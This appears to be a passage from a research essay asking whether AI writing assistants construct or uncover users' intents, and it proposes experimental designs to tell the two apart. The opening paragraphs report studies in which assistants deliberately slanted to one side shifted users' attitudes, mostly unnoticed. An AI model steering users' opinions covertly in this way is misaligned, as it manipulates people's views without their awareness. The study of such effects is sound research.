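Experiments with writing assistants show that such influence is possible. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

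*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports similar effects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

The researchers deliberately slanted these assistants and measured attitudes soon afterwards, so ordinary assistants may have weaker effects and the shifts may not last. The experiments also concerned opinions on public questions, not the conditions a document must meet. But someone who has never thought about a document's tone is probably easier to sway than someone who already has a view on the death penalty.

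### Designs that could tell discovery from construction

Consistency after the exchange does not prove that an intent existed before it. The people whose bids followed the last digits of their social security numbers still bid more for a better wine than for an ordinary one, even though the general level of their bids was arbitrary. Similarly, a user who came to like blunt prose during an afternoon of drafts might ask for it consistently for months.

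A better test would randomly give half of the users a blunt first draft and half a gentle one, then let everyone revise for as long as they liked. If the two groups finish at 6.1 and 5.9 on a ten-point scale of bluntness, the first draft made little difference and people revised towards a preference of their own. If they finish at 8 and 4, the first draft had a large effect on the final version. Some people may stop early because revising is tedious, which would make it look as if the draft had shaped their intent, so the researchers should show everyone versions from across the scale before they accept one.

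Group averages could still hide a mixture of people who had a preference and people who didn't. To tell them apart, researchers could ask each person to produce two comparable documents some weeks apart, starting one from a blunt draft and the other from a gentle one. A user who ends up near 6 both times probably had a preference beforehand, while one who ends up at 8 and then at 4 probably didn't, unless something changed her mind in between.

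Predictions would help test Simonson's view. Before the exchange, a program could use documents the user wrote or approved to forecast details she has not mentioned, and the researchers could hide the forecast from her and the assistant. If people end up with the predicted details whichever drafts they see, and do so more often than typical tastes would explain, they had the disposition beforehand. A failed forecast would be harder to interpret, because the program may just have been bad at forecasting.

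DimSteer asks people to write down their intended changes first, which is also useful, but writing them down may itself form an intent. To test this, researchers could ask only a random half of the participants to do so and check whether the two halves end up with different documents. They could also mix in sliders made for somebody else's prompt. If participants say they had wanted those adjustments as often as they do for sliders made for their own prompt, their agreement is poor evidence that the sliders revealed something about them.
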